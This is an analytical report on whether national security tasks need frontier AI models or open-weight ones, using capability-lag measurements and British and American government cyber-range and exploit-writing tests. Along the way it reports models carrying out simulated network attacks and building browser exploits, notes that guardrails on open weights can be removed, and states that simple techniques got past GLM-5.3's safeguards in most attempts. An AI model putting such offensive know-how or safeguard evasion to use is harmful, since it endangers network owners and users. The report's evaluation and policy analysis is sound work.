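# Which national security tasks need the most capable AI models?

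## Frontier models, open-weight models and the time between them

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not their developers have released them. In late 2026 the best-known ones come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anyone can also download, free of charge, models that score about as well on tests as frontier models did some months earlier. Governments that want to use AI for national security therefore have to decide whether each job, from breaking into a computer network to planning a campaign, needs the best model or could be done as well with a free one that is a few months behind.

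### Who holds the weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. These numbers are set during training and hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has the file has the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on machines it controls. Customers send requests and get answers, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can record, refuse or charge for it. The developer can also cut off a customer or withdraw the model from everyone. A government can press the developer to use those controls. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should be released, given worries about safety and national security, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with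 U.S. safety debate*.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights. The *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page of Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, with a few lines of code for running it on the user's own machines. Getting the machines is harder, because at one byte per parameter the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, which takes a cluster of specialised chips. A state can afford such a cluster. People with less money can use models small enough for consumer graphics cards, which match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding on the *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

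Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. It can delete its own file, but other people's copies remain on machines it cannot see, where it can neither count nor refuse requests. Many open-weight models carry licences that restrict their use, but these restrain only people who choose to comply. Safety training is not much of a barrier either, because users can remove the guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. A developer who worries about misuse therefore has to act before publication. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits, according to the company's account as described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Exploits are working methods of using a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend.

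A model needs more than open weights to count as open source. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An army can run and retrain such a model without knowing what data it was trained on.

Unreleased models, which developers use internally or share with a few partners, can be well ahead of anything on sale. Outsiders usually learn of them through their results. In November 2026, for example, a research system from the group PSI proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model.

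### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs equally well on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest way to measure it, which is to find an open model's score on an index that combines many tests, then count back from the day its weights came out to the first day the public could use a closed model with that score or a higher one. For example, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier.

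The lag depends on which date counts as the model's release. Willison (2026) recorded at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. It was in effect a closed model for twelve days, and counting from the start of that period would give a lag of 52 days. After an open release, the lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

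Epoch AI's general figures average over such rises and falls. They are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The record in November 2026 was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

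In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the leading models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months for the period since 1 January. For each day of that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. To test significance, they recalculated the whole index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and they treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

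That rule favors open models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5 but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. On the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier. But the gap to Gemini 3 Pro is under two points, and the uncertainty on each score is several points wide. If the two models count as tied, the lag is measured from 11 December 2025 at the earliest, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and is a little over four months at most. Epoch AI reports that its average lag would rise from four months to six if an open model needed the higher central estimate to count as a match.

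The six-month figure seems to fit the gap in ECI scores better. Between January and May 2026, the best open model scored on average 8 points below the best closed one, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The top score in Epoch AI's list of record-holders rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 162 in June 2026, a little over one point a month. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes more than six months.

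The record has since risen faster, gaining twelve points in the five months from June to November 2026, while the previous twelve points took ten months. Epoch AI changed its scoring method in between, but this moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The estimate of the pace is rough because it uses only two end points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was above trend. Still, if the faster pace holds, a four-month lag at the end of 2026 represents about twice as large a difference in ability as it did at the start of the year.

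Epoch AI's May figure is its latest general average, but others have published newer measurements. Mozilla's September report puts the gap at five ECI points on 1 September. It also estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from the evaluator METR's data on how long a task, in human working time, models can complete. Raschka's figure of 93 days, for 3 December, is the most recent. The best American open-weight model on that date, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. By this measure, a government that will not run Chinese weights is about six months behind, compared with three for one that will.

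The lag between frontier and open-weight models has varied over time. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. In 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini. The lag also differs by skill. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured four to seven months on cyber tasks.

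Even the choice of general index can change how far open-weight models appear to trail the frontier. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a sister of the index Raschka used. That put it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 53. On that evidence, an open model had nearly reached the frontier. On Epoch AI's index, however, Astra and Fable 5.1 are not equal. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that Astra is more capable, so a model that matches Fable 5.1 may not match Astra.

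The lag also measures the age of the closed model that today's open models match, so it is at best a guide to when they will match today's best closed model. The best model is usually overtaken within months. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, but Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. An organisation that insists on having the top model has to be ready to change models several times a year.

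### Why the real distance is probably larger

Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are not in circulation. A plausible explanation is that their developers tune them harder to public benchmarks. A security agency's own problems are more like a private test than a public one, so the four-month figure may not apply directly to its work.

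The other reason is that the index covers only models that outsiders have tested widely, and the leading companies do not always release their most capable ones, for reasons of safety, commercial advantage or secrecy from rivals. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an equally good open model appears in August. The published lag is four months, but the company and any agency it gave early access had a lead of seven months. If the company never releases the model, the calculation leaves it out. Raschka adds the same caution to the December figures.

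Nobody knows how much to add, and any estimate must also allow for models that Chinese developers may be keeping private, which public scores can't reveal. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead. But Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good private models.

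### The tasks in question

Officials and lawmakers in Washington fear that China will use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions, Axios reported in the same article. Broken down into separate jobs, the claim that the best model decides the outcome has a different basis in each case:

- Attacking computer networks: one overlooked flaw can open a whole network, and a stronger model may find the flaw that a weaker one misses.
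- Defending computer networks: defenders have to find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them, so a model that finds them first buys time.
- Codebreaking: breaking a good cipher takes new mathematics, which may come only from the strongest models.
- Weapons research: a model that reasons better about physics, chemistry and engineering might save years of failed designs and experiments.
- Operational planning: a headquarters that works out and compares its options faster and better than the enemy's can move first.
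- Strategic analysis: in a crisis, a slightly better reading of what a rival government intends could be worth more than any weapon.
- Countering an adversary's AI: if the other side's AI agents attack or deceive at machine speed, perhaps only a model as capable as theirs can keep up.

All seven arguments are plausible on their face. A model may be useful for some of these tasks as soon as it is good enough, whatever the opponent has, while others may depend on having a better model than the opponent's at that moment.

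The difference matters for international agreements on AI. A state that promised to forgo frontier models could still use every open-weight model in circulation, so it would give up only the frontier's extra capabilities, and only until open models caught up. If open models can already do a task, the state gives up little and the promise barely restrains it. Similarly, a government offered access to another country's closed model in return for restraint gains only what open models can't already provide, and the supplier can revoke that access. Rules that cover only closed models don't restrict what states can do with open ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk does not so far extend to open ones. Open models also keep improving, so an agreement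 that looked fair when two governments signed it could be worth much less to one of them six months later.

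## What would make a military task depend on the best model

In a threshold task, a model becomes useful once it reaches a fixed level of ability, however good the opponent's model is. Translating captured documents is an example. An army that can translate them accurately gets the same benefit even if the enemy has a better translation model. So once open-weight models translate well enough, a frontier model adds little.

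Success in a contest task depends on being better than the opponent at the time. Suppose two states search the same program for the same hard-to-find flaw, one to exploit it and the other to repair it. If each attempt with the first state's model is ten times as likely to succeed, and both states make attempts at the same rate, the first state will find the flaw first about ten times out of eleven. If both models then improve tenfold, those odds stay the same. The second state therefore cannot just wait for its model to reach a fixed level of ability, but it could even the odds by making ten times as many attempts.

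Many tasks combine a fixed skill requirement with a contest against an opponent. Breaking into a neglected network takes a fixed level of skill, but if the owner starts using AI to find and repair flaws, the attacker has to compete with the owner. How much the best model adds also depends on whether the user can try again after a failure, whether the gain lasts once others catch up, and whether people, data or hardware limit the result.

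### How a gap in ability changes the chance of success

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, rates them on a scale that links a lead in ability to the chance of success. Its method, item response theory, comes from the study of exams, where it serves to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the chance that a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ is

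p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In this formula, a given increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CAISI's charts use units in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If the weaker model solves a task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 9, and so succeeds 10 times out of 19, or 53% of the time. The same sum for other tasks gives:

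| Weaker model succeeds | Model 400 points stronger succeeds | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 9% | 8 |
| 10% | 53% | 43 |
| 24% | 76% | 52 |
| 50% | 91% | 41 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

The stronger model helps most on tasks that the weaker one solves sometimes but not reliably. On easy tasks both nearly always succeed, and on very hard ones both nearly always fail. A 400-point lead makes success roughly ten times as likely on very hard tasks, but a success rate that is already 90% cannot rise tenfold. The Decoder, a technology news site, was therefore only partly right to describe 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task.

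Gaps of this size occur in practice. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. DeepSeek scored 96% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On a test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Under the formula, a 44% chance of success on a single task would rise to about 92%. The measured difference is smaller, probably in part because a test mixes tasks of many difficulties, and some are too easy or too hard for the lead to matter. A single rating also hides differences between skills, so a planner interested in one job needs a rating for that job.

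### Retries, lasting gains and other limits

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts, which is about the chance that the model 400 points stronger has in one attempt. On very hard tasks, the weaker model needs about ten times as many attempts to match the stronger one, so it can be the better choice if each attempt costs less than a tenth as much.

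Repeated attempts by a weaker model can substitute for the best model only if the user can tell a success from a failure. A user can test an exploit by running it, but can't check a forecast of a rival's intentions until the rival acts. Failures also have to do little harm. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The simulation had no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network the first failure might alert the defenders. Finally, the attempts have to be independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail in the same way a thousand times.

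A three-month lead in AI models is worth more if the side that holds it can use it to gain something permanent. A side that steals a secret or repairs a flaw keeps that gain even if its rival has an equally good model a month later. Other gains shrink once the rival catches up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of cheap drones in Ukraine, which helped the weaker side find and strike targets until both sides had them and the early advantage eroded.

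The model may also be a small part of the job. If a model writes a software repair in two hours and an agency takes thirty days to install it, a model that works twice as fast saves one hour. Sometimes the best model is unavailable. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access to its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or field equipment. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that cloud models may also be out of reach on ships, aircraft and forward bases, where an enemy may jam communications. A weaker model that runs on local hardware is more useful there than a stronger one that troops cannot reach.

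By these criteria, the seven tasks differ a good deal. The entries below are starting guesses, to compare with the evidence on each task:

| Task | Threshold or contest | Can the user retry? | Does the gain last? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks | Threshold against weak defences, contest against strong ones | Until the defenders notice | Stolen data does; access may not | Routes into the target, skilled operators |
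| Defending networks | Contest | Until an attacker gets in | Yes, for each repaired flaw | Time to test and install repairs |
| Codebreaking | Mostly threshold | Yes | For messages already intercepted, but not after a change of cipher | Computing power, intercepted messages |
| Weapons research | Mostly threshold | Yes, at the price of another experiment | Until rivals match the design | Laboratories, materials, field tests |
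| Operational planning | Contest | On paper, but not in battle | Rarely | Data on both sides' forces, commanders' time |
| Strategic analysis | Threshold for routine work, contest in a crisis | Rarely in a crisis | Rarely | Secret information, leaders' attention |
| Countering an adversary's AI | Contest | Sometimes | Rarely | Speed of response, authority to act |

### Wonder weapons

The most dramatic argument for needing the best model is that a short lead in AI could produce a weapon that ends the competition. Mitre (2025) made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd for the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that equals or surpasses humans across a wide variety of mental tasks. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding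 and exploiting flaws in enemy cyberdefences that one strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in cyberspace.

Such a strike would be a contest with a lasting gain. If it worked, it would hardly matter if the victim got an equally good model three months later. But the attacker could not retry and would have to succeed everywhere at once, so a small advantage against each target can become a large one for the whole operation. Suppose the victim could retaliate from any of twenty networks, and the attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all twenty is only 12%. A model 400 points stronger would have a 98.9% chance against each network and an 80% chance of disabling all twenty.

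This supports using the best model, because a long series of easy steps can be hard to complete without a failure. But the attacker would still be taking a large risk. Even with the stronger model, there is a one-in-five chance that some network survives, and with a hundred networks, at least one would survive about two times in three. The attacker could not rehearse on the real targets without giving the operation away, and an enemy with no working cyber forces might still have missiles. Mitre says only that AGI might make such a weapon possible, and doesn't estimate how large a lead the attacker would need.

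A lead in AI could be dangerous even if it never produces a decisive weapon. Mitre warns that governments' beliefs about a first-mover advantage could become as important as the technology. A state that expects a rival to gain such a weapon within months has a reason to act before then, even if that expectation is wrong.

### Leads that compound

A lead of a few months would also matter more if it grew. The best models now help to build their successors, so the company with the best model might improve faster than its rivals and extend its lead. The strongest evidence on whether improvement is speeding up comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About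 Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

That conclusion rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

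*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI R&D. It also reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

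Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what such a doubling implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two count equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

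Cotra concludes that progress could compound very quickly, since better models would speed up researchers even more. But in the same calculation, AI that made researchers ten times as fast would only double the speed at which Anthropic's models improve, because the other inputs hold back progress.

A company can speed up without widening its lead if its rivals speed up too. METR compared Anthropic mainly with Anthropic's own past, so evidence about rivals has to come from elsewhere. Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at four months in early 2026, and Raschka put it at 93 days in December. The two figures come from different indices, but they give no sign that the lag is growing. If the lag holds steady while the frontier speeds up, open-weight models must be improving faster too.

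Those figures leave out unreleased models, so a lead compounding inside Anthropic would not appear in them until release. AI research also has most of the properties that favour the best model: rivals compete, a failed experiment wastes only computing time, and a better method carries over to the next model. But it produces a better model, which a government still has to turn into something its forces can use.

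### Months of lead and years of adoption

The Cipher Brief calls an AI lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official whom it interviewed, says that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, connects them to command systems and has better operational data. In his testimony, Mitre cites Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) and says the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first.

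Dotterrer concludes that no country can keep an AI breakthrough to itself for long, so the advantage goes to the country with the computing power, skilled people and organisation to put new models to use. Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can deny others enriched uranium and precision equipment. AI methods spread through published papers and open-weight models, and the chips to run them are on sale around the world.

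The argument that adoption matters more than having the best model is strong for tasks that involve a large organisation. An army that wants AI to help plan a campaign needs access to its own data, staff who know when to distrust the model, and commanders willing to act on the result. A better model doesn't provide any of these. The argument is weaker for tasks that a small team can do alone. A dozen specialists looking for flaws in foreign software can start using a new model the day they get access, without waiting for the rest of the army.

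Adoption also doesn't have to take years every time. Once a headquarters has connected one model to its data and trained its staff, replacing that model with a better one should be much quicker. Dotterrer notes that the Pentagon has directed its organisations to integrate commercial models within thirty days of public release. If they met that deadline, a model with a 93-day lead over open models would give them about two months of exclusive use, but if they took two years, open models would long since have caught up. Dotterrer warns that meeting the deadline requires powerful computing infrastructure that is flexible enough for frequent model changes.

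### Lag, substitutes and actual use

The catch-up time that matters is the opponent's own, which can differ from the published lag. Commey's paper distinguishes the lag between release dates, the time a particular actor needs to get an adequate substitute, and the time when an attack or defence is in place. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so anyone without such a machine still had no practical substitute. A state that steals a closed model's weights, however, has a substitute before any open-weight model catches up.

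Commey builds these times into a mathematical model of whether a developer should withhold an AI model that could do harm. Each group has a constant chance per unit of time of getting a substitute through its own research, theft, a leak, access bought through a middleman or a foreign release. In the baseline case, sophisticated adversaries need 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders need 1.43. After one year, an adversary therefore has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Withholding gives adversaries the advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

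The model also gives the chance that defenders with early access can protect themselves in time. If defenders put protection in place at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and the developer releases the model to everyone after a time τ, the chance that protection comes first is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, adversaries need three months, and early access lasts a year. The defenders' chance of success is 11%, and longer early access would hardly raise it. The absorption argument uses roughly the same numbers, with a lead of months and an adoption time of years. If the defenders needed only thirty days, the same formula would give a 75% chance. A three-month lead can therefore help an organisation considerably if it adopts quickly.

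The baseline numbers are illustrative, and the best policy depends heavily on them. When Commey varied the inputs within narrow ranges, keeping the model under the developer's control was the best of four policies in 8% of cases, compared with 32% when the ranges were wide. Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, which fits open-weight releases poorly because everyone can download the same file on the same day.

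Commey treats an actor as either having an adequate substitute or not. This suits threshold tasks, where a model only has to be good enough. If a hostile state already has such a model, withholding another one does not take that ability away, and may leave the developer's own country with weaker defences. In a contest, whether the hostile state's older model is an adequate substitute depends on what its opponent is using, because the model may be enough against one opponent but too weak against another with something newer.

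## Tests of open and closed models on attacking computer networks

Evaluators can directly test whether an older model is an adequate substitute for a newer one in attacking computer networks by giving both the same target and recording how far each gets. AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, ran most of the comparisons published in 2026. Open-weight models trailed closed models by much more on some targets than on others.

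### Single skills and whole attacks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 call for one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, so this limits how much a model can think and try.

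GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from 2025.

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about twenty machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about twenty hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, and that gap is the upper end of AISI's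 estimate of four to seven months.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse, falling short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model on cyber tasks. On the range, it therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months, so AISI's headline figure describes the best open-weight model of the time better than it describes open-weight models in general.

The gap is larger on the range partly because small differences in reliability add up over 32 steps, as they would in a strike on twenty networks at once. A model on the range can retry a failed step until it runs out of tokens, but it also has to keep track of what it has found and follow a plan for hours.

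GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as the eleventh, where it stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long task. The difference matters to an intelligence service because an operator who steps in when the model gets stuck can make up for poor planning more easily than for missing skill. AISI also gives the range result less weight than the results on the 70 tasks because it has only a few ranges.

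### The April jump and Kimi K3

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from February 2026 or earlier, and the best models had improved a lot by July. In April Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 soon completed it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By the middle of May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten. That version also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten runs, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). GPT-5.5 and every earlier model had failed Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

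Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it completed one of its ten runs, apparently the first completion by any open-weight model. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The average step is a better guide to the gap than the success rate, because ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely. With one success in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, with 95% confidence.

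In the same test, the gap was wider for writing exploits. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. According to CAISI, a model earns partial credit at up to 16 milestones, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

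Kimi K3 earned 32% of the credit and GLM-5.2 24%. The best American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Partial credit overstates the weaker models' ability, because an exploit that only crashes a browser doesn't give an attacker control of anything. Kimi K3 reached the last milestone on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it on 20 on average. A skilled person might be able to finish an exploit that Kimi K3 had started, but this test did not measure that.

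Kimi K3's weakness at exploits was a surprise because it had done well on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on answers from Anthropic's models about general knowledge and programming. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this way. If the accusation is right, copying may pass on less hacking skill than general ability, because closed models refuse many requests for help with attacks, which leaves fewer answers to copy. The lag on cyber tasks would then be longer than the general lag for as long as Chinese developers relied on copying.

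### Whether the gap is closing

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, also from July, agrees with AISI's result on single skills. CAISI found the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

The closed models' scores differ considerably from one another. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in this run of the test, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI also used 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to find hidden text. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of these, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%. An agency choosing between the two closed models would therefore want Mythos Preview for writing exploits, but might do slightly better with GPT-5.5 on capture-the-flag problems.

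AISI's figures in months suggest that open-weight models are catching up, but CAISI's scores suggest that the difference in ability has hardly changed. In late 2025, CAISI tested models on Cybench, an older set of capture-the-flag problems. GPT-5 scored 73.5%, the best open-weight model in the comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss, scored 49.5%, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 40%. GPT-5's odds of solving a problem were 2.8 times those of gpt-oss and 4.2 times those of Kimi K2 Thinking. In July 2026, on the newer set, GPT-5.5's odds were 3.7 times those of GLM-5.2 and about five times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32% from a subset of the problems.

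The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ. But it is consistent with AISI's finding, since each month of lag means a larger difference in ability when frontier models improve faster. The lag in months is relevant to a defender who wants to know how long there is to prepare, while the difference in ability is relevant to someone deciding whether to attack a particular target now with an open-weight model.

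### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, that the model can build complete exploits without human help, which Mythos Preview first did about five months earlier. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its view of the model's strength has some outside support, since CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

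Epoch AI's estimate is lower. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index for cyber skills. If those months are counted back from GLM-5.3's August launch, it matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview can also be true, because GLM-5.3 may do it less often or on easier flaws.

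The lag of six to seven months is also longer than the four months that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in general. But open-weight models are not always further behind on hacking than on other tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February on cyber tasks, but only those from December 2025 on its wider set of tests.

For some real attacks, the lag makes no difference. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on Firefox, whose developer publishes repairs some time before shipping them to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published repairs and built working exploits against six recent releases. The exploits would have let an attacker read files on a user's computer if the user merely loaded a web page. This was a threshold task with a time limit, because the model only needed to be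 good enough to finish before the update arrived. The published repairs also narrowed its search for the flaws. The experiment tested only one model, so it does not show how much faster a closed one would have been.

### A model with less hacking data

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before it published the model's weights in November. If this had reduced all of the model's hacking skills, the newest open-weight model would have been less useful to an attacker than its general scores suggested.

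In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026, about five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published. AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the most capable closed models of June and notes that Anthropic has since built more capable ones. It concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same since July.

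*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a range called Doing Life in three of ten runs. The range is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods switched off. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 worked with the same tools. As with Kimi K3, ten runs leave a lot of room for error, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%. The match between the two models is more convincing because it appeared on all three ranges.

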